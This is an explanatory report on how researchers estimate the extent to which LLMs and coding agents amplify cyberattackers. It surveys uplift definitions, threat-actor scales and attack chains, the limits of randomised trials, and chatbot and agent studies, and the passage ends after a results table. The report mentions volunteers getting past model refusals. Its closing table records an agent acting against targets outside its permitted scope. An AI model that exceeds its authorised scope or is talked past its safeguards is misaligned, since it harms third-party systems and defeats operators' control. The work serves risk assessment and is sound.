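# Assessing how far LLMs amplify attackers' cyber capabilities when direct measurement is infeasible

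## What does it mean for an LLM to amplify an attacker?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write, explain things and produce computer code. These skills can help both people who protect computer systems and people who break into them. If a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, the owner can repair it, but an intruder may be able to use it to break in. Concern about intruders has led researchers to ask how much more an attacker can do with an LLM than without one.

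*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of this question among more than 200 open problems. Anwar and colleagues asked how far LLMs lower the technical expertise that a successful cyberattack requires, and whether LLMs let attackers carry out social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) on a larger scale and in a more personal way. They suggested running user studies to see how white-hat hackers (professionals who attack systems with the owners' permission) benefit from a model, and building benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) to track how well a model writes code on its own. The evidence at the time was "mixed", since people had used LLMs to create novel attacks but generally needed some know-how of their own. Anwar and colleagues thought better coding models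 might remove that need. They left the net effect on security open because defenders use the same tools.

The question has more than one source. For the fear of lower barriers, they cite a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024) mapped generative AI's abilities onto the phases of a cyberattack a few months before the list appeared in a journal.

### Uplift and its baseline

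Researchers call this amplification *uplift*, meaning the difference between what an attacker achieves with an LLM and what the same attacker would achieve without it. The *baseline* is whatever the attacker has without the LLM, and the size of the uplift depends heavily on it.

How much an LLM amplifies an attacker depends on the baseline, so an estimate means little until the reader knows which baseline was used. Suppose an untrained person has to break into a practice machine built with deliberate weaknesses. Without tools or reference material, he never gets in. He needs four days with a search engine and free software, two days with last year's model, and one day with the new model. Compared with having no tools, the new model makes an impossible task possible in a day. It saves him three days compared with the search engine and free software, and one day compared with last year's model.

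Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, settle on conventional tools as the baseline, meaning open documents, search engines and ordinary software. They express uplift as a ratio,

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of a person with the model and H is the performance of a person without it. A value of 1 means no help. If we measure performance by speed, the new model in the example scores 4 against the search engine and 2 against its predecessor. Against no tools, H is zero and the ratio goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that someone previously incapable has become a threat. They also want every experiment to include the model working alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

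Other work places the baseline elsewhere:

- Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, start from a world in which attackers make negligible use of AI or none, and draw on attack statistics mostly from before attackers widely adopted it.
- Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, gave about half of 157 participants access to AI and compared them with control groups that had none.
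- Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Under Amazon's wording, the baseline includes last year's models because they are publicly available tools, so it rises with every release. A developer using such a standard could find a small increase in attackers' capabilities each time, even as the total increase over a world without LLMs kept growing. A fixed no-AI baseline captures that total, though it is less useful for measuring what one particular release adds.

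The meaning of "uplift" is also unsettled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses: a RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, has meant improvement from one model version to the next. Many of the capability thresholds that developers set for themselves do not specify whether the human in the comparison already has AI help. Developers also do not agree on how much uplift is too much, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the terms "significant", "meaningful" and "material" uplift all leave that judgment to the developer.

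### New attacks, more attacks, and attacks that run themselves

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes *capability uplift*, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. For example, capability uplift lets a novice complete an intrusion that was previously beyond his skill, while throughput uplift lets a criminal group run the same fraud against fifty times as many victims, even if nobody in the group has learned anything.

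Gains in capability and gains in throughput are hard to separate in practice. If an attack takes an expert a year, it is possible in principle, but few people will ever attempt it. If the same attack takes a week, it becomes a new option for most attackers. Murray and colleagues instead distinguish efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims). Their scheme has the advantage of treating access to harder targets as a separate gain, which the distinction between capability and throughput tends to hide.

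Rodriguez and colleagues treat the risks from autonomous systems, where an AI does most of the work, as a separate category. The idea of uplift is harder to apply to these systems. If a person supplies little more than a goal, what the person achieves with the model is nearly the same as what the model achieves, and the person's own skill makes little difference. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' safety policies cover both whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. An autonomous system could work continuously and on many targets at once, whereas a human operator gets tired and can attend to only so many victims.

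### Who the attackers are

How much a model helps depends on who is using it. Someone who has never written a program can learn a great deal from it, while a state agency already employs people who know more than the model does. To distinguish these cases, researchers rank *threat actors*, the people and groups who carry out cyberattacks, by skill and resources. A widely used scale comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in full. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", or OC.

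| Level | Kind of operation | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
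| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The scale ranks operations rather than people, so a skilled group that launches untargeted attacks is carrying out low-level operations. Murray and colleagues extend the scale to actors, defining an OC3 actor, for example, as one that performs operations up to OC3 and no higher. Insiders are rated OC3, although they have far less money and skill than a syndicate, because they already have access to the organisation.

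Most developers' policies focus on the least skilled attackers, at the bottom of this table. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these policies generally set no thresholds for "advanced persistent threats", which are highly skilled and well-resourced groups. Such groups may get less immediate value from a model, but they may also be the most capable of causing great harm, so a small gain for them could matter more than a large one for a hobbyist. Developers also haven't settled how to compare an LLM that helps many novices a little with one that enables a single actor to mount a very large attack.

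### The stages of an attack

An attack is a sequence of steps, called an *attack chain*, and the attacker can fail at any of them. One standard description, the Cyber Kill Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), weaponization (preparing the means of attack), delivery (getting it to the target), exploitation (using a weakness), installation (gaining a lasting foothold), command and control (directing that foothold remotely), and actions on objectives (carrying out the attack's purpose, such as stealing data or disrupting a service). MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour, divides that behaviour into 14 "tactics". Murray and colleagues build on the catalogue because it suits both simple attacks and long, elaborate ones. They caution that real attackers skip some tactics, repeat others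 and do not always follow the listed order.

Because an attack is a chain of steps, help with one task may do little for the attacker overall. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the attacker succeeds at the first half the time and at the second one time in fifty, so he completes the attack once in a hundred attempts. A model that makes the first step certain only doubles his chances, to one in fifty, while one that makes the second step certain raises them to one in two. The hard step is the *bottleneck*, the stage that most limits who can carry out the attack, or how often. An LLM could get an impressive score on a test of the easy step, but that score would be almost no evidence of uplift.

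### Chatbots, agents and practice targets

Researchers can't ethically let a volunteer attack a hospital to see whether a model helps, so they use substitutes. In a *capture-the-flag challenge* (CTF), the solver has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system isolated from real ones. Security professionals used these exercises for training and competition long before anyone gave them to a model. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the solver can try a multi-step attack. The Frontier Model Forum rates ranges as more realistic than CTFs, though agents in them may face no defenders.

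What the model can do in such a place depends partly on how people use it. A *chatbot* answers questions, and the user decides whether to trust each answer, carries out the step and comes back with the next problem. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and try something else over many steps with little guidance. The user's own ability limits the result less with an agent than with a chatbot, and that limit may nearly disappear.

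RAND has tested both chatbots and a coding agent on the same challenges. Aguirre and colleagues' volunteers almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and leading 2025 models as chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost below $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened mostly when a process hung.

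The change is striking, but the models were both newer and acting instead of advising, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed. The targets also had nobody defending them. Still, the change makes any finding about "LLMs" hard to interpret without knowing whether the LLM was a chatbot or an agent. The distinction also matters outside the laboratory, because threat actors linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents in operations across the stages of an attack, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

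### From ability to harm

People discussing AI and hacking often conflate four quantities: what a model can do, how much it helps a given person, how often attackers use it, and how much harm follows. A high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the next. A model may solve a hard challenge but add nothing for an expert who could solve it anyway. It may help a great deal but go unused because attackers have a cheaper method. Or it may be widely used in frauds that cause little additional loss.

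In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) criticise researchers who treat success on a benchmark as direct evidence of risk. They argue that a capability test identifies a hazard and provides part of the information needed to estimate how often it will occur. That frequency also depends on whether the tool cuts attackers' costs, lets them operate at scale, is easy to use and gets past defences. The severity of the consequences depends on who adopts the tool and whether it enables new kinds of attacks or attackers.

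Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Several studies had shown that LLMs write effective phishing emails, and the technology looked cheap and easy to adopt. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. An industry group's count fell suddenly in 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. They also raise the possibility that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply.

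The example illustrates the distinction better than it supports any conclusion about phishing today. Its figures predate capable agents, and slow adoption could also explain them, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. A count of reported attacks would also miss the effect of an LLM that made each email more likely to work without changing the number sent.

Developers and governments mostly want to know about harm, but ability is the easiest of the four to test. Evaluators cannot directly measure how real attackers perform with and without a model, so they usually test what the model can do on safe tasks and then reason about how someone could misuse that ability. For this they draw on security experts and on *threat models*, which are explicit accounts of who might attack, what steps they would take, and where a model's help would make the difference.

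## Why can the amplification not be measured directly?

A conclusive experiment would resemble a drug trial. Researchers would recruit several thousand working attackers, from petty fraudsters to state hackers, and randomly assign half to use an LLM for a year and half to work without one. Both groups would keep attacking real companies, hospitals and governments. At the end of the year, the researchers would add up the money stolen, data lost and services interrupted by each group. The difference between the totals would be the amplification, measured as harm.

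Nobody can observe the same attacker over the same year both with and without the model, so a study has to compare different people. Attackers who choose to use LLMs may be more skilled or more ambitious than the rest, so comparing users with non-users could mistake differences between the people for an effect of the tool. Deciding by coin toss who gets the model makes the two groups alike on average. This design is a *randomised controlled trial* (RCT), and researchers often call an RCT of AI assistance a "human uplift study".

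In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running randomized controlled trials (RCTs) in fields including biology, cybersecurity and education. An RCT assumes that the treatment stays the same throughout, that the control group does not receive it, and that participants do not affect one another's results. The interviewees described problems with all three assumptions, even though most of them had not had to study real criminals.

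### Attackers and victims

Criminals have no reason to join a study that records their crimes, and state hackers' employers would forbid them to take part. Researchers therefore recruit students, security professionals or other experts. Paskov and colleagues note that these participants' motives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, think that drawing participants from a truly representative population is "probably impossible". Paying participants for success can imitate an attacker's motivation, but it also attracts people who mainly want the money and gives the control group a reason to cheat.

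Persistence is also hard to imitate. Volunteers stop when the session ends, while a determined attacker may keep trying for months. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest putting at least 100 people in the group that gets the model if the imagined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. A group that size gives a rare success more chances to occur, but a hundred students working for an afternoon each are still a poor substitute for one person who keeps going.

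The outcome is a harder problem than the participants. Researchers cannot ethically or legally let the attacks go ahead, so they either stop before any harm is done or use a substitute target. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon that took the first approach. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, and specialists estimated how likely each plan was to work. Nobody carried out any of the plans, a limit that Gupta and colleagues call "irreducible".

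Cyber researchers usually replace the target with a practice machine. One of Paskov's interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried about whether such environments were realistic: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a study has to restrict participants to a few routes of attack, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. This matters in hacking because a real intruder can pick whichever route the model makes easiest.

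### A control group without LLMs

In the ideal experiment, half the attackers have no LLM, and such people are getting hard to find. The control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, as one interviewee remarked, but anyone can use a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that search engines now show AI-written answers even to people who have not asked for them.

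METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also had difficulty measuring how much AI helps software developers. In early 2025 it had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and again decided at random whether each task would allow AI. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

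The raw results suggested that AI shortened tasks by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks these figures probably underestimate the speedup and are very weak evidence of its size. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from joining. The participants were paid volunteers who did legitimate programming work and wanted to help. A criminal would have much less reason to give up a useful tool for science.

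Researchers can instead compare a new model with an older one, but if that baseline rises with each release, the comparison can hide growth in total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Developers often release a product to some users before others, and one of Paskov's interviewees suggested that researchers could compare the two groups without running a trial. This could work well for office software, but to study cybercrime this way, researchers would need to know who the attackers were, which of them had access to the model and what damage each had done. Attackers try to hide all of that.

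### Rare disasters and fast models

Even an experiment with willing attackers and a clean control group would probably not capture a model's effect on the worst attacks, because they are rare. Suppose one attacker in 10,000 causes a disaster in a given year, and a model doubles this rate. With 1,000 attackers in each group, the expected number of disasters is 0.1 without the model and 0.2 with it. Most likely neither group would cause any, and the result would look as if the model had made no difference. Even the risk without LLMs is an estimate, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds from historical rates, case studies and expert judgment.

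A larger or longer trial would catch more events, but the model would be out of date by the end. Vaccaro and colleagues, who favour uplift studies, concede that models advance "week to week" while a large study can take months to plan, run and analyse. Repeating a study for each release requires new participants, because people who have already done the tasks are no longer novices at them.

Models can also change during a study. One interviewee saw a model start refusing requests after an unannounced update and had no way to get the earlier version back. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service rather than of one model. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers.

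No such arrangement would stop users from getting better at using LLMs. Another interviewee complained that studies don't separate how well people use a model now from how well they would use it a few years after its release. The decision whether to release a model depends largely on the latter, but the developer has to make it before those years have passed.

Secrecy makes the existing studies harder to use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says that the sensitivity of the institute's work prevents it from publishing "the full scope of our methods and research objectives". Paskov's interviewees discussed 16 studies and expected three of them never to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The reports that developers publish can also lack detail. One interviewee said that it was often very difficult to tell from a developer's report on a model whether participants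 had had a day or a week, or whether they had taken a multiple-choice exam. Researchers can still run experiments without publishing these details, but outsiders can't check the results. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal to give fuller accounts to vetted readers.

### What the number would mean

Romero-Severson and colleagues write that uplift "is not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize as a measurement". They propose describing the attacker first. For a lone amateur who wants to cause a disturbance, uplift might mean finishing a procedure at all. For someone who needs a certain quantity of a toxin, it might mean a higher yield. Uplift is also hard to define in hacking, because a model could greatly improve an attacker's capability without changing his throughput, or the reverse.

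An average can hide a large gain for one participant. If a model does nothing for 99 participants but turns the hundredth into a capable intruder, the average gain is tiny. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than on average effects.

The word "amplification" is slightly misleading because it implies improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes it from the neutral term "treatment effect". A treatment effect can be negative, as it was for the programmers METR studied in early 2025.

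*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that one developer's policy does not define "material uplift". Gupta and colleagues supply a definition. A model gives material uplift if it raises the score on at least one of their measures by at least 10% of the scale and the gain is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This must hold both for plans people wrote with the model from scratch and for plans they first wrote alone and then revised with its help.

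Only the radiological plans passed. Revising with the model improved the practical, non-scientific side of the chemical plans, so a rule based on revision alone might have produced a different result. In at least one field, one kind of plan improved while the other got worse.

Researchers also disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for claims of new causal effects, to guard against false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues accept 0.05 and want lenient corrections, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. Their reasoning suits a safety decision better, since a small study under a strict test will often find no significant uplift simply because it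 is small.

### The comparison with biology

Biologists can't allow the real outcome either, but they have run an experiment that comes closer to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off. The researchers issued the computers and blocked LLMs for the internet group, and only four of its 76 members reported occasional use of AI tools. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core tasks.

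The trial measured whether people could carry out physical procedures on living cells, using laboratory tests to determine who succeeded. Cells behave the same way whatever the person handling them intends. But a company's staff may notice and block someone who breaks into its network, and a practice network can only imitate that response. For a single step, a harmless task can therefore resemble the dangerous one more closely in biology than in hacking.

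Even so, the trial did not settle how large the effect is. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but participants succeeded less often than that, which left the study with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models have appeared and novices' ability to get help from them will probably change. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

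By contrast, the task that Romero-Severson and colleagues used in their pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory was too easy to separate the groups. On the first attempt, three of the five people with an LLM finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, but nearly everyone with AI may fail such hard tasks too, which would leave few completions to compare. Scoring each step separately helps. Hong and colleagues did this and found the LLM group ahead at 21 of 22 steps, although the same people did no better at finishing.

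*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect in tests on a computer, where access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a researcher with only the computer-based result could easily have overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because videos convey manual technique better than text does. The gap between computer-based tests and real performance may be smaller for hacking, which is itself done on a computer.

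### What more money could buy

Vaccaro and colleagues grant many of these difficulties but argue that researchers have neglected a feasible measurement. In their framework paper, they call for harmful-uplift studies to become as routine as benchmark scores, with dedicated funding, a secure register run by national AI safety institutes, and uplift levels that would trigger a regulator's review. They are right about the neglect, since eight of the nine public evaluations in their table concern chemical, biological or similar weapons, and the only cyber entry is Meta's study with 62 of its own volunteers.

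To keep up with new models, they propose running human trials occasionally and forecasting uplift in between from benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. If the forecast passes a set level, they run a new trial. For the practice tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones before using that task as a guide to a more dangerous one.

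The proposal is sensible but hard to apply in cyber research. The weights have to come from earlier human trials, and the one cyber study in the table has no uplift figure. Checking safe tasks against other safe tasks also doesn't test whether results on a practice target carry over to a real victim, so that has to be assumed.

However, enough money and a developer's cooperation would overcome much of the difficulty. Researchers could then measure how much a fixed version of a model helps a certain kind of volunteer on a certain practice target, compared with the internet alone or an older model. They can issue locked-down computers, recruit more people and score partial progress. The AI Security Institute plans studies of this kind with less skilled people. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that one such study takes weeks to months, too long to repeat for every release.

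Even with unlimited funding, researchers could not assign LLMs to real attackers and count the damage, observe enough catastrophes to compare their rates, or learn before a release how people will use the model years later. A trial with volunteers also doesn't measure whether attackers would adopt the model at all, a gap that Lukošiūtė and Swanda stress.

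## What have experiments with human volunteers found?

Few published experiments have compared how people attack practice systems with and without an LLM. The early experiments gave volunteers a chatbot, and the benefit was small or uncertain. Agents have since produced much larger effects, although some of that evidence comes from agents working with almost no human help.

### Chatbots in 2023 and 2024

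In June 2023, Hamin and Scott ran a week-long exercise for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. They wanted to see what ChatGPT could do for beginners, because many accounts of hacking with it at the time came from experts who already knew what to ask. Three of the four participants had no coding experience, and the fourth had three years of it. They played online war games that teach the basics of penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One series of levels took place on a remote file system and another on a website, and solving a level gave the password to the next. On each level, a participant used either ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other web pages.

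ChatGPT was most useful for small, well-defined tasks. Participants reported that asking it for a command was much faster than working one out from search results. It helped less once the levels became open-ended. It also refused to answer some questions that sounded like hacking, although participants got past some of the refusals.

Beginners also had trouble catching ChatGPT's mistakes. It couldn't run code in those sessions, but it sometimes gave an answer that looked like program output. One wrong answer had 25 of its 30 characters right, including those at the start and the end. A participant who trusted another wrong value lost more than an hour to it, and described the chatbot's approachability as "kind of a false comfort".

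Hamin and Scott concluded that ChatGPT was not yet ready to guide novice hackers through unfamiliar systems. Their study had four participants, which is far too few to estimate uplift. The levels also differed in difficulty, so differences in the times could be due to the tool, the task or both.

A year later, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, reported a larger experiment on Meta's Llama 3 405B. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a practice challenge with search engines and no LLM, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, in which they were encouraged to use Llama 3 as a chatbot. The researchers divided each challenge into phases and recorded how many people completed and how long they took.

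With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's success rate changed by a statistically significant amount, and no non-expert completed every phase of either challenge. The experts' comments were mixed, and one expert was glad to learn that the AI was as bad as they were at these exercises.

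The order of the two hours makes the comparison hard to interpret. Everyone used the model second, so they could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would make the model look more useful than it was. If half the volunteers had started with the model, the effects of practice would have roughly cancelled out. Wan and colleagues also list possible distortions that would make the model look less useful. Some sessions may have run into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers may have let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have complete output.

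Llama 3 also had little hacking skill that volunteers could draw on. Wan and colleagues let the models attack a practice machine on their own in 85 runs, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest.

### RAND's randomised trial

Aguirre and colleagues avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning each person to work with or without AI. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted exercises in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, including some cybersecurity experience.

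The exercises formed three end-to-end attack chains, and participants had to complete every stage of a chain to finish it. The AI group could use models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all at or near the frontier in 2025.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5 points. However, the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant across the chains and skill levels.

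Aguirre and colleagues treat the larger gain for novices as limited evidence of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled people most, as other studies have found. The technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy chain, since more of them could presumably finish it without AI.

Most of the novices' gains came on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every stage. Such help allows more people to reach the difficult stages of an attack, but does not necessarily get them through. This pattern is consistent with the results on the harder chains and with the researchers' recommendation that future measurements concentrate on bottlenecks.

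AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures cover only people who finished, and random assignment does not ensure that the finishers in the two groups are comparable. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would count in the AI group, while similar novices in the control group would give up and not be counted. The figure for novices would then understate how much time AI saved.

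Half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. That is appropriate for assessing criminals who use ordinary commercial accounts, but it would underestimate the help available to those who have found a similarly capable model that seldom refuses.

### Why a small trial can miss a large effect

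Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. If a difference fails this test, the treatment may have no effect, or it may have a large effect that is hidden by the variation among a small number of people.

In a hypothetical trial with 40 people in each group, 8 finish without the model and 15 finish with it, so the model seems to add 17.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit such a result, runs from about −2 to +37 points. The result is not significant because that range includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 35 points, which most people would find alarming.

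The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the model in the invented trial truly raised completion from 20% to 37.5%, a trial of that size would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the gain. For an 80% chance, the researchers would need a little over 100 people in each group. Most uplift studies are smaller. Of the 16 that Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed with their interviewees for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), half had 110 participants or fewer in total, and only three had more than 1,000.

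Very difficult tasks reduce statistical power further because they leave few successes to compare, as happened in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. RAND could tell from its harder chains that chatbots had not made them easy, but not whether AI had, say, doubled a tiny chance of success.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only large effects, because success rates varied so much between people and so many other factors could have interfered. Yet they also call the uplift for experts and novices "negligible", which doesn't follow. Their non-experts completed 22% more phases with the model, and the experiment couldn't establish whether this was due to luck, practice or real help.

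Researchers need a narrow confidence interval around zero to show that a model makes no important difference. With 1,000 people in each group and a 20% success rate in both, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 percentage points either way, and a reader could reasonably rule out a larger effect. Meta and RAND both had far fewer volunteers.

It would also be wrong to treat RAND's 18-point gain for novices as established. Aguirre and colleagues estimated effects for several chains and skill levels, and when researchers make many estimates from small groups, some come out large by chance. The trial supports a more limited conclusion, that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable novices to complete difficult attack chains with any regularity. They may have helped novices a good deal with an easy one.

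### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a re-test by Sperisen and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the trial. The re-test used no volunteers, and Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It ran on publicly available models, not on Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview, which had attracted most of the recent attention but was available only to a restricted group.

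An agent reads the real output of its commands, so it can notice the sort of error that delayed one of the Atlantic Council's participants by more than an hour. The researchers did so little during the re-test that their skill can hardly have affected the outcome.

The re-test measured what an agent can do rather than what people can do with one. It had no control group, and no novice operated the agent. The original trial provides part of the missing comparison, since almost nobody in it finished the harder chains with a chatbot. If a novice can install the agent and give it similar instructions, their chance of finishing those chains should rise from almost nothing to nearly the agent's own, as Sperisen and colleagues also conclude. They concede that some non-technical people may find the installation daunting, but note that a chatbot can help with it.

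Aguirre and colleagues' result is still valid for the 2025 chatbots their volunteers used, but by the time it was published, better models and a better way of using them were available. A developer who cited the trial in mid-2026 as evidence that AI gives novices little help would have been relying on results from older tools when attackers could use better ones.

How far the re-test's results apply outside the exercises is less certain. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems (those without the latest fixes) "very soon, if not now". That is plausible for neglected, unmonitored machines, which are much like the practice targets, but less so for organisations whose staff can detect intruders and respond. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests should include such defenders, and that AI may be strengthening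 them too.

The low cost also calls for some caution, because in at least one case a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a finding in its own right, since real systems may contain traces of an earlier break-in that the owner never fully cleaned up.

Repeating the trial with agents would create the opposite problem. Nearly everyone in the AI group would presumably finish, so the results could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Harder exercises might soon become too easy as well. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult cyber range the AI Security Institute had built.

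### People working with agents

Unlike the re-test, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people using an LLM with people working without one. The researchers paired 40 participants, mainly by experience of penetration testing, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member had no LLM. Each participant spent eight hours testing a separate copy of the same network, in which only an outer zone was directly accessible.

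Participants had no set flag to find, so they decided for themselves what to pursue and reported every security weakness they could demonstrate. Two experts independently rated how serious each finding was, and each participant's score was the total points for their findings. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a person, on the same network and with the same time limit.

| | 20 people with the agent | 20 people without an LLM | Agent alone (one run) |
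|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on an internal machine | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Actions against targets outside the permitted scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

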